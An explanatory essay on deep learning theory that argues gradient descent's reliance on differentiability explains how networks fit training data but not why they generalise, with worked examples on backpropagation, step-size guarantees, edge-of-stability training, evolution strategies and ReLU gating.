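# Why gradient-based training works on differentiable models, and why that does not explain generalisation

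## The claim, and the difference between fitting and generalising

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs on a set of examples match the answers supplied with those examples. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random parameters, calculates how a slight change in each one would affect the error, moves them all a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots are all trained with some version of this procedure, which requires the network's output to change smoothly as the parameters change.

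We already have the answers to the training examples, so a network that only reproduced them would be useless. A useful network must generalise, which means giving correct output on inputs that were not among the examples. The smoothness argument explains well why training reduces the error on the examples, and people often offer it, or something close to it, as the reason neural networks work. Whether it also explains generalisation is a separate question. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, theory is far from fully explaining either fitting or generalisation, but in practice fitting the training data is seldom a problem and generalisation is a much bigger one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is on its way, but concede that no unified framework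 yet explains why networks learn to do what they do.

### Training error and expected error

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, dataset, task and learning rule. In a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, the input x is the list of pixel values in one photograph, and the correct answer y is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The architecture fixes the form of the model f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. The model outputs a number that the user reads as the probability of a dog. A loss ℓ defines the task by measuring how wrong one output is. With the squared loss, (f(x; θ) − y)², an output of 0.8 for a photograph of a dog gives a loss of 0.04, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.81. The learning rule is gradient descent.

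The dataset is a list of n photographs with their answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The usual theory treats each pair as an independent draw from one source, a probability distribution P that nobody can write down but that could go on producing pairs of the same kind. Three definitions rest on this set-up:

- Training error: R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), the average loss over the n training examples.
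- Expected error: R(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], the average loss over fresh pairs (x, y) from P.
- Generalisation gap: R(θ) − R̂(θ).

Statisticians call the first two empirical risk and population risk, and Isola (2024) uses the same terms in *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture. Either error can also be measured as the share of wrong answers instead of the average loss.

A computer can calculate the training error exactly because it is a sum over a finite list. Nobody can calculate the expected error exactly, so developers estimate it with a test set, a batch of examples from the same source that they keep out of training. With ten thousand test photographs and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. This holds only if the test examples had no influence on the model. The textbook Deep Learning with Python warns that a developer who tries many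 configurations and keeps whichever scores best on the held-back examples is, in effect, gradually training on them. Developers therefore commonly keep a third batch, the validation set, for such choices and use the test set only once, at the end.

The training error is a poor estimate of the expected error because gradient descent adjusts θ to make the training error small. Isola gives the example of Paul, an octopus that picked the winners of football matches by swimming towards one of two flags, and was right six times out of six. Paul's error on those matches was 0, but if each pick was a coin toss, his expected error was 1/2, and so the gap between the two was also 1/2. Another octopus picking at random might have got three of the six wrong. Its gap would have been 0, but its expected error would still have been 1/2. A small gap is therefore not enough by itself. The expected error is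 the training error plus the gap, so both have to be low.

Expected error, as defined, measures performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, points out that scientists usually also want a model of a physical system to hold for inputs quite unlike those in the training data. Networks sometimes achieve this. For example, Isola and his collaborators trained one to turn computer-traced outlines into photographs of cats, and it also worked on hand-drawn sketches. But a low expected error on P does not guarantee that a network will work on such different inputs.

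### Three questions about a model

A model can fail on new photographs for different reasons, and theorists separate three questions. Can the model represent a good function, meaning one with low expected error, at some setting of θ? Can training find parameters that fit the examples? Will the fitted model be right on new inputs?

A classical result shows that a network can be capable of representing a function even when gradient descent would have trouble finding the right parameters. In his *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021), Telgarsky proves that a network of about ρ/ε simple units can come within ε of any function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds ρ. The proof cuts the interval into strips of width ε/ρ and gives each strip one threshold unit, which switches from 0 to 1 at the strip's edge and adds the amount by which the target has changed since the last edge.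 This construction requires knowing the target function all along the interval, and it involves no training. Gradient descent would have trouble finding such a network because moving a switching point slightly leaves the output unchanged at almost every input. The slope with respect to the switching point is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to move it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise treats what a network can represent as a question that comes before training.

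For the third question, Isola uses the example of a filing cabinet, a "model" that stores every training input with its answer, returns the stored answer when that input comes up again, and returns 0 for everything else. Its training error is 0, but it does very badly on new photographs unless the right answer is nearly always 0.

Telgarsky puts the questions into one equation. Let f̂ be the trained model and f̄ some reference model of the same architecture that has low expected error. Then

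R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄)] + [R̂(f̄) − R(f̄)] + R(f̄).

The terms on the right cancel in pairs until only R(f̂) remains, so the equation is true of any two models. The last term concerns representation and measures the error of the best available function. The second bracket concerns optimisation and compares how well the two models fit the training set. The first and third brackets measure the difference between error on new data and error on the training set, with the sign reversed in the third. The first does this for the trained model and the third for the reference model. Suppose the reference model errs on 2% of new photographs and 1.5% of the training photographs, while the trained model errs on 6% of new photographs and none of the training photographs. In percentage points, the four terms are 6, −1.5, −0.5 and 2. A good function was available, and the trained model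 fits the training photographs even better than that function does, but it errs three times as often on new ones. Only the first bracket raises its error above the reference model's.

### The argument under examination

The usual explanation of why gradient-based training works runs as follows.

1. The model's output is differentiable in its parameters, and the loss is differentiable in the output.
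2. The output depends on features, intermediate quantities that the model computes from the input, and training can adjust the parameters that shape those features.
3. Therefore the local slopes of the loss show how to change every parameter, including those behind the features, so as to lower the training error.
4. Therefore the trained model will do well on new inputs.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the model. Line 1's mention of the loss matters because the share of wrong answers is not differentiable. That share stays constant as an output changes gradually, then jumps when the output crosses the cut-off between "cat" and "dog". Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, such as the squared loss.

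Line 3 is elementary calculus. The gradient ∇R̂(θ) is the list of slopes of the training error with respect to each parameter, which a computer obtains by the chain rule. A small step of size η against the gradient changes the training error by about −η‖∇R̂(θ)‖², which is negative unless every slope is zero. This result is local, so it guarantees that a small enough step lowers the training error but does not determine how far a long run of steps will lower it.

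Line 4 is a further step that people seldom state explicitly. They usually imply it with the word "learn", which covers both fitting the examples and coping with new ones. The training error R̂(θ) is computed only on the inputs x₁ to xₙ, so lines 1 to 3 concern only those inputs, while line 4 concerns R(θ). Inferring line 4 from the first three lines requires an additional premise about the training procedure, the model or the data.

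### Smooth in the parameters, smooth in the input

One such premise is that networks are smooth in the sense that a new input resembling a training input gets a similar output. The smoothness in line 1 is of a different kind, so it does not supply this premise.

Line 1 holds the input fixed and varies θ. That is the property that makes gradient descent possible, as the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* also stresses. Smoothness in the input holds θ fixed and varies x. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, measures it in the standard way: a function is K-Lipschitz if

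‖f(x₁; θ) − f(x₂; θ)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

If K is small, changing a few pixels cannot change the output much. Rosca treats the preference for such functions as an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour one function over another when both fit the examples.

Smoothness in θ and smoothness in x do not imply each other. With one parameter per training example, the filing cabinet is f(x; θ) = Σᵢ θᵢ·1[x = xᵢ], where 1[x = xᵢ] is 1 if x is the i-th training input and 0 otherwise. The output is linear in θ, and gradient descent on the squared loss brings every θᵢ to the correct output yᵢ. As a function of x, however, the same model is a set of isolated spikes at the training inputs. Its features are fixed, so it satisfies line 1 but not line 2. The function f(x; θ) = ⌊θ⌋·x, where ⌊θ⌋ is θ rounded down to a whole number, shows the opposite case. It is a straight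 line in x, but its derivative with respect to θ is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent never changes θ.

Deep Learning with Python conflates the two. It states that the map from inputs to outputs "has to be smooth and continuous because it must be differentiable", since gradient descent would otherwise be impossible. Common image networks are continuous in their inputs, but gradient descent does not require this, because it needs slopes only in θ. Gradient descent also trains language models, whose inputs are words, with no continuum between one word and the next. Nor does continuity bound K, so a continuous function can still change sharply between two similar photographs. However, the textbook does not rely on this point to explain generalisation, which it attributes mainly to the structure of the data.

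There is a real connection between the two, though it concerns how steep the slopes are and not whether they exist. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) traces it to the first layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix of parameters W₁. The rest of the network receives x only through the product W₁x. Let g be the slope of the output with respect to that product. By the chain rule the slope with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ and the slope with respect to x is W₁ᵀg. Both contain g, and it follows that

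‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖ / ‖x‖.

So if the output at a training input x is only weakly sensitive to the first-layer parameters, it is also only weakly sensitive to small changes in x, provided that W₁ is not large and x is not close to zero. The two sensitivities were strongly correlated in measurements on two image networks, one trained on pictures of clothing and the other on small colour photographs.

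A related confusion is between smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the inputs. A solution is called "flat" if the loss barely rises when the parameters shift. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) cites a case of a flat solution whose output still varied sharply with the input, and other work in which solutions in steeper regions were easier to fool with small input changes. The paper recommends always checking whether a claim about smoothness refers to weights or to inputs.

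### Four points, two curves

A straight line passes through the four points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A second curve passes through the same points, but it dips below the line between the first and second, rises above it between the second and third, dips below it again between the third and fourth, and then climbs steeply. Both have a training error of 0 on these points. At x = 2.5, the line gives 2.5 and the curve gives about 1.6. At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 28.

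The straight line and the weaving curve both belong to the family f(x; c) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), with c = 0 for the line and c = 1 for the curve. The family is smooth in both x and c. At each of the four training points, the product multiplying c is zero, so neither the output there nor the training error depends on c. The error's gradient with respect to c is therefore zero for every c, and gradient descent leaves c at its initial value. At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 28, and which is better depends on where the points came from.

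Rowan trained ten networks, each from a different random start, on noiseless data from a one-dimensional curve, and repeated this for three widths of the training region. Inside the region the networks agreed. Outside it they tended to disagree at all three widths. Expected error does not cover this disagreement, because it concerns inputs unlike the training data.

Networks that fit their training data equally well can also differ on new inputs from the same source. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an experiment in which a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, learned to add numbers modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible pairs, say 30%. It soon got every training pair right, and its training loss was almost as low as it could go, but it did no better than chance on the remaining pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on those pairs rose from chance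 to near-perfect within a few thousand steps.

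## How a differentiable model turns its error into a change for every parameter

Gradient descent can improve a parameter only if a slight change in it alters the loss. Whether it does depends on the network's units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. With one input x, weight w and bias b, the total is z = wx + b.

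### One example, two units

Suppose the input is x = 2, the correct answer is y = 1, and the parameters are currently w = 0.5 and b = −2. The total is then z = −1.

A threshold unit outputs 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Here it outputs 0, so the squared loss is 1. Raising w to 0.501 moves z to −0.998, and the output is still 0. The slope of the loss is therefore zero with respect to both w and b, and a gradient step of any size leaves both unchanged. A nearby setting, w = 1, would bring z to 0 and make the output correct, but the loss falls in a single jump at that point, so the slope at w = 0.5 does not reflect the improvement.

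A sigmoid unit replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. At z = −1 it outputs 0.269, and the loss is (0.269 − 1)² = 0.534. The chain rule gives the slope of this loss as a product of simpler slopes:

- The loss changes with the output at the rate 2(0.269 − 1) = −1.462.
- The output changes with z at the rate 0.269 × (1 − 0.269) = 0.197.
- The total z changes with w at the rate x = 2, and with b at the rate 1.

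Multiplying these gives −0.575 for w and −0.287 for b. Both slopes are negative, so both parameters should increase, w by twice as much as b. The table shows one step of size η = 0.5 for each unit.

| | Threshold unit | Sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | 0 | 0.269 |
| Loss before the step | 1 | 0.534 |
| Slope for w | 0 | −0.575 |
| Slope for b | 0 | −0.287 |
| New w | 0.5 | 0.787 |
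| New b | −2 | −1.856 |
| Output after the step | 0 | 0.430 |
| Loss after the step | 1 | 0.325 |

A sigmoid unit can also get nearly stuck, because differentiability ensures that a slope exists but not that it is large enough to be useful. At z = −10, the unit's output changes with z at a rate of only 0.000045, so an update with the same step size would barely change w.

### Passing slopes back through the layers

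In a network with several layers, the input to one unit is the output of another. Suppose the input of 2 in the example came from an earlier unit with input 4, weight v = 0.5 and no bias. Suppose also that this unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its total is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it outputs 2.

The loss depends on v only through the earlier unit's output. We already know that the loss changes with the later unit's total at the rate −0.287. That total changes with the earlier unit's output at the rate w = 0.5, so the loss changes with that output at the rate −0.144. The earlier unit's ReLU is on its rising part, where its slope is 1, and the unit's total changes with v at the rate 4, so the slope of the loss with respect to v is −0.144 × 4 = −0.575. Because we reused the −0.287, this took only two more multiplications.

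Backpropagation applies this reuse to a whole network. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores the output of every layer. Let hₖ be the list of outputs of layer k, let zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ be its totals, and let δₖ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to those totals. Starting from the last layer, the computer works backwards with two rules:

- The slopes for the weights Wₖ are δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ, meaning that each weight's slope is the slope at the unit it feeds, times the value that came in through it.
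- The slopes for the layer below are δₖ₋₁ = (Wₖᵀδₖ) ⊙ φ′(zₖ₋₁), where φ′ is the slope of the unit's fixed function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Computing the slopes for all the weights takes about twice as many multiplications as running the model, however many parameters there are. The forward run uses each weight in one multiplication per example. The backward run needs about two per weight, one to pass the slope down and one to obtain the weight's own slope. The forward and backward runs together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward run alone. The main additional requirement is memory, because the computer has to keep the layers' outputs until the backward run reaches them.

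The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge each parameter separately, rerunning the model each time to see how the loss changes. Nudging w from 0.5 to 0.501 in the sigmoid example lowers the loss by 0.000575, which gives the same slope of −0.575. But a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion such runs, plus one for comparison. If one run took a second, this would take about 250 years, while backpropagation would take about three seconds.

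Searching for an ordinary computer program is harder still, because a program has no small changes. If a program returns the larger of two numbers by checking whether a > b, replacing ">" with "<" makes it wrong on every pair of unequal numbers. Deleting a character may stop it running. A program of 100 symbols, each drawn from an alphabet of 50, has 4,900 variants that differ in one symbol and almost 12 million that differ in two. Running one variant gives little indication of how the others would do, and a program two edits from correct may score no better than one that is nowhere near correct. For a differentiable model, a single gradient predicts the effect of every small change, including changes to all the parameters at once. The predicted change in the loss is the sum of each parameter's slope times its change.

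### What one step guarantees

This prediction is exact only for infinitely small steps, because the slopes themselves change as the parameters move. To say something about steps of a definite size, we need a limit on how fast they change. Write L(θ) for the training error, and suppose that for some number β

‖∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ β‖θ′ − θ‖ for all θ and θ′.

Telgarsky derives the standard guarantee from this condition. Move in a straight line from θ to θ′. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most tβ‖θ′ − θ‖. Adding up these differences along the line, where t averages one half, gives

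L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Now let θ′ be the result of a gradient step, θ − η∇L(θ). The middle term becomes −η‖∇L(θ)‖² and the last becomes (βη²/2)‖∇L(θ)‖². Together they give

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever the step size η is between 0 and 2/β and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed fall is greatest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L‖²/(2β). If β is 20 and the squared length of the gradient is 4, a step size of 0.05 lowers the loss by at least 0.1.

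If the step is repeated, the gradient must become small at some point, because the loss cannot fall below zero and so cannot keep dropping by large amounts. But the gradient is also small at a poor local minimum, at a saddle point (where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others) and on a plateau. The threshold unit in the example had a gradient of zero from the start, yet its loss was 1. Telgarsky shows that gradient descent approaches the lowest possible loss if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss of a neural network generally is not convex, so establishing whether training reaches zero error requires a separate argument.

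The guarantee also does not apply to new inputs, since the derivation would be the same if every training example had a wrong answer. Even for the training loss, it covers only steps that use the exact gradient. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so a single step can raise the average loss over the whole training set.

### Kinks

Telgarsky points out that the condition on β is false for standard deep networks, because the ReLU is not differentiable at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. The missing derivative at zero is a minor problem, because a total rarely equals exactly zero, and when it does the software uses one of the two slopes. The more serious problem is that the gradient jumps when a total crosses zero, so no finite β limits how fast it changes.

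The guarantee can fail when the loss is |θ|, a V-shaped function made by adding ReLU(θ) and ReLU(−θ). At θ = 0.01 the slope is 1, so a step of size 0.1 moves θ to −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. However small the step size, some starting points are close enough to the kink at θ = 0 for the loss to rise.

Gradient descent trains ReLU networks well but does not train threshold networks at all, although both kinds of unit are differentiable everywhere except at one point. The ReLU is continuous, and any change in its output accumulates from its slopes along the way, so those slopes help predict how the output will change. A threshold unit's output changes only at the one point where it has no slope, so its slopes elsewhere do not predict the change. Training therefore needs slopes that predict how the loss will change over the distance of a step, and "differentiable" is only an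 approximate name for this property. Telgarsky notes that many useful properties of smooth losses carry over to ReLU networks, and he obtains similar bounds for these networks by other means.

### Training beyond the guarantee

Step size is a bigger problem for the guarantee than kinks are. On the one-parameter loss L = ½aθ², where a is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. If a = 20 and η = 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so θ changes sign at every step but shrinks towards the minimum. If η = 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2 and the swings grow without limit. In general, θ diverges when a exceeds 2/η. For a loss with many parameters, the quantity corresponding to a is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

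Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/η, even when training succeeds. They computed each step from the full training set, which practitioners almost never do, so random batches played no part in the result. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small colour photographs. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose through nearly all of training. With η = 0.01, for which the boundary is 200, it rose to 200, and the parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. About 215 steps later the training loss spiked. On the quadratic loss above, the swings would have kept growing, but here the training loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at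 200 or just above it.

Smaller steps keep training stable but make it slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 iterations with a step size small enough to be stable throughout, and 1,000 with a larger one. In a bigger image network trained with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so the step size would have to be below about 0.0009 to be stable throughout. Cohen and colleagues regard training at the edge of stability as the norm for standard networks on this dataset. They state that they do not claim any connection between sharpness, as they define it, and generalisation.

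Why do the swings not grow until training collapses? Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the answer to a term that the usual quadratic approximation leaves out. A loss with two parameters, L = ½cx², is enough to show the effect. Here c is the curvature in the x direction, but it is also a parameter that training can change. The slope with respect to c is x²/2, so every step lowers c, and lowers it more when x is far from zero. Start with x = 1, c = 22 and η = 0.1, so that c is above the boundary of 20. At first x swings further at each step, and the loss rises from 11 to about 110. By the ninth step, however, c has dropped below 20, and from then on the swings shrink. The same thing happens in a network. When the parameters are displaced by a distance x along the steepest direction u from a point w, the gradient there is approximately

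∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w),

where S is the sharpness. The middle term produces the swings. The last term makes each step also a small step down the slope of the sharpness, and it grows with the square of the swing.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this mechanism to describe the whole path. Over several swings the positive and negative values of x cancel, so the middle term averages out, but x² does not. The averaged path therefore follows the loss gradient plus a term that penalises sharpness, ½m∇S, where m is the average of x². They set m to the one value that holds the sharpness at 2/η, so that the reduction from the swings balances the tendency of training to raise it. The resulting smooth curve, called a central flow, stayed close to the actual path of gradient descent on several kinds of network. They also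 proved that the loss never rises along this curve, which restores a version of the descent guarantee for the averaged path but not for the individual steps. However, the loss falls no faster than it would if the parameters followed the gradient from the same point.

The derivation of the curve is informal and covers only training on the full dataset. The curve is less accurate at large step sizes, and large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the swings. Unlike the central flow, it therefore reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles. Why sharpness rises at all was still unexplained in 2024. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if the level at which it would settle is above its starting level and the effective step size allows the increase.

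Language models behave similarly, with exceptions. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked a measure of sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and found that it dropped early on, then rose through the remaining stages examined. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models of up to 787 million parameters, trained on small batches. At points during training, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated different step sizes. In one run, after they corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, the approximation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so training was close to the edge of stability. Without the correction, the approximation diverged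 at every step size, even though the real training remained stable. Training near the edge was common but not universal, and it disappeared when the step size or the batch was small enough.

The inequality above explains why small steps lower the loss, but practical training often takes steps too large for it to guarantee a decrease. These steps still work because of how the curvature of a network's loss responds to the swings they cause. That response is specific to these losses and does not follow from differentiability alone. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws that they expect a theory of deep learning to build on.

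### Training without differentiating the model

A model can also learn by a slope-based method when it has no useful slopes of its own. Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, add random noise to the parameters many times over, measure the loss of each noisy copy, and move the parameters towards the noise that did well. In effect, this minimises the average loss of the noisy copies,

L̄(θ) = E[L(θ + σv)],

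where v is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. L̄ is smooth even if L has jumps, because a small change in θ only slightly changes the probability that a noisy copy lands on one side of a jump or the other.

The threshold unit from the beginning of this section has w = 0.5 and b = −2. With noise of size σ = 0.5 on both, its total reaches 0 or more in 18.6% of the copies. Those copies output 1, so the average loss is 0.814. Raising w to 0.6 increases the share to 23.7%. The averaged loss has a slope of −0.478 for w and −0.239 for b, where the original loss had a slope of zero for both. These slopes have the same two-to-one ratio as the sigmoid unit's, because averaging the jump over bell-shaped noise turns it into an S-shaped curve.

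Nobody has to differentiate L to obtain these slopes, since

∇L̄(θ) = (1/σ) E[v · L(θ + σv)].

The right-hand side contains only losses and random numbers, and a computer can estimate it from a finite number of copies, called the population. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that for very large models the result comes close to the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough and the loss is differentiable near the current parameters. On a differentiable model, evolution strategies therefore follow noisy estimates of much the same slopes that backpropagation calculates exactly.

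Evolution strategies can work even when the gradient estimate is very noisy. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a population of 30 to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the estimate combines only 30 random directions out of 8 billion, and is on average almost at right angles to the true gradient. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods. Evolution strategies also did better than those methods on the other six models tested.

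One possible explanation is that most random changes to an already trained model barely affect its score, so the useless part of each update does little harm. The models in these experiments had already been trained on large amounts of text with ordinary gradient-based methods, and fine-tuning only had to adjust them. MeZO, a method that uses even fewer resources, estimates the slope along one random direction from two runs of the model. According to *TerMeZO* (2026), this fine-tunes language models with no more memory than it takes to use them, because the method has no backward run and so doesn't need to store values for one.

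Training from scratch is more demanding. Sarkar and colleagues built a small language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers. Its non-linearity comes from cutting off results too large for an 8-bit integer at the maximum, rather than from a separate function like the sigmoid. They trained it without backpropagation to predict text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on held-out text. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58.

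This shows that a language model can learn from scratch without being differentiable. It is weaker evidence that evolution strategies are the better method, because the two models had different architectures. The Transformer also used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas large models usually train with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. The run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. A population of two, comparable to MeZO, did much worse than the larger populations on the same batches.

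Some methods for low-precision models combine gradients with trial and error. Rounding a model's weights to a few bits reduces the resources needed to run it, but a gradient step may then be too small to change any weight. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) notes that random proposals can require many runs of the model because there are so many possible settings. Its method uses gradient information to propose new low-bit settings, measures the loss of each, and selects among them.

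## How features that depend on the input make learning possible

Slopes help only if changing the parameters can make the model respond differently to different inputs. Networks do this through their features. The simplest network with adjustable features has one layer of hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(zⱼ), where zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ.

The j-th feature is φ(zⱼ), where φ is a fixed function such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. The parameters wⱼ and bⱼ determine which inputs the feature responds to, and aⱼ determines how much the feature adds to the output. If the features did not depend on x, the output would be the same for every input. Under the squared loss, the best such model would predict the average answer.

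### Which parameters an example changes

For the squared loss on one example (x, y), the chain rule gives three slopes for each unit:

- for aⱼ: 2(f(x) − y) · φ(zⱼ)
- for wⱼ: 2(f(x) − y) · aⱼφ′(zⱼ) · x
- for bⱼ: 2(f(x) − y) · aⱼφ′(zⱼ)

The factor 2(f(x) − y) measures how wrong the output is and is the same for every parameter. The rest of each slope depends on how the unit responds to this input. If a ReLU unit's total is negative, both φ and its slope φ′ are zero, so the example changes none of that unit's parameters. Different examples therefore adjust different parts of the network.

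The exclusive-or problem shows why this matters. The answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. A linear model, c + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, cannot solve it, because its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the correct answers sum to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If each error is the output minus the correct answer, the total error on the first pair is therefore 2 more than the total error on the second. The sum of the squared errors is smallest when all four errors are 0.5 in size. The model then predicts 0.5 for all four inputs and has a mean squared error of 0.25.

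Two ReLU features are enough to solve the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

When x₁ + x₂ is 0, both features are 0. When it is 1, the features are 1 and 0, and when it is 2, they are 2 and 1. The outputs are therefore 0, 1 and 0, as required. The output is still a linear combination of the features, but these are not linear in the input.

Gradient descent can also adjust the features. Suppose the second unit's bias is −0.8 instead of −1, with everything else as in the solution. The output is then 0.4 too low at every input except (0, 0), and the mean squared error is 0.12. At each of those three inputs, the slope of the squared error with respect to the bias is 1.6. The unit is off at (0, 0), so the slope there is 0, and the average over all four inputs is 1.2. A step of size 0.1 on this bias alone moves it to −0.92 and reduces the mean squared error to 0.019.

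A person could also have supplied the feature x₁x₂ by hand, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ solves the problem. Learned features are useful when nobody knows which ones to supply. The essay *Adaptive Basis Functions* compares the two approaches on a wavy curve between 0 and 1, using the squared error summed over 101 points. The error was 0.113 with twenty fixed step functions and 0.155 with 21 fixed sine and cosine terms. It was 0.000125 with seven sigmoids whose heights, positions and widths were adjustable, which also made 21 parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the learned features, because the fixed waves had frequencies of at most 10 while the curve contained frequencies of 13 and 23. It also measures only how well each model can fit a known curve.

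### Gates that open and close with the input

A ReLU unit multiplies its total by a gate, which is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. In a deep network, a signal can travel from an input to the output along many paths, each passing through one unit per layer. If the network has no biases, its output is a sum over these paths. Each path contributes its input value times the product of its weights if all its gates are open, and nothing otherwise. The weights are the same for every input, but the set of open paths depends on the input, so different inputs can use different sub-networks. The output is linear in the input as long as no gate switches.

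Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated the learning of gates from the learning of weights. They used two networks of the same shape, one to set which gates were open and the other to produce the output using those gates. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the set-up with the highest accuracy overall, fixed gates from a randomly initialised network gave 67.1% accuracy on the test photographs. Fixed gates from a trained network, with the weights trained again from a random start, gave 79.7%, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same design.

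All of these models got nearly every training photograph right, so random gates were good enough for fitting. Learned gates did better on new photographs, and their advantage grew during training. Accuracy rose from 72% with gates copied after ten passes through the data to about 79% with gates copied after sixty. On handwritten digits, an easier task, learning the gates added only about two percentage points. The reported accuracies are the best that each run reached on the test set, so they are probably all slightly too high.

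Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates hold almost all the useful information in a trained network. The copied gates recover nearly all the accuracy, but they are not independent of the weights, because the trained network's weights determined when they opened.

Later work simplified the gates. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) used a purely linear network to compute the totals that control the gates. It also replaced the input to the weight network with a constant 1, so that the photograph could affect the output only through the gates, and this did not reduce performance. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) compared a linearly gated network with a ReLU network on CIFAR-10. The linearly gated network reached 73.2% on the test photographs and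 the ReLU network 72.2%, although the linearly gated network fitted fewer of the training photographs. A network with no gates, whose output was linear in the input, reached only 40.8%.

A gate is a threshold and has no useful slope, but gradient descent can still learn it in a ReLU network because the same weights control both the gate and the size of the signal that passes through it. While the gate is open, the signal provides a slope, and a step that changes the weights also moves the boundary at which the gate closes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's two-network design breaks this link, so they had to replace the hard gates with sigmoids to train both networks together. This version reached 77.1%.

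### Attention

The attention layers in a transformer also depend on the input. Each layer updates its representation of each token (a word or part of a word) by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights computed from the text itself. Two matrices of parameters turn each token's representation into a "query" and a "key", and the inner product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a different sentence reverses the scores, the weights reverse too, without any change to the parameters.

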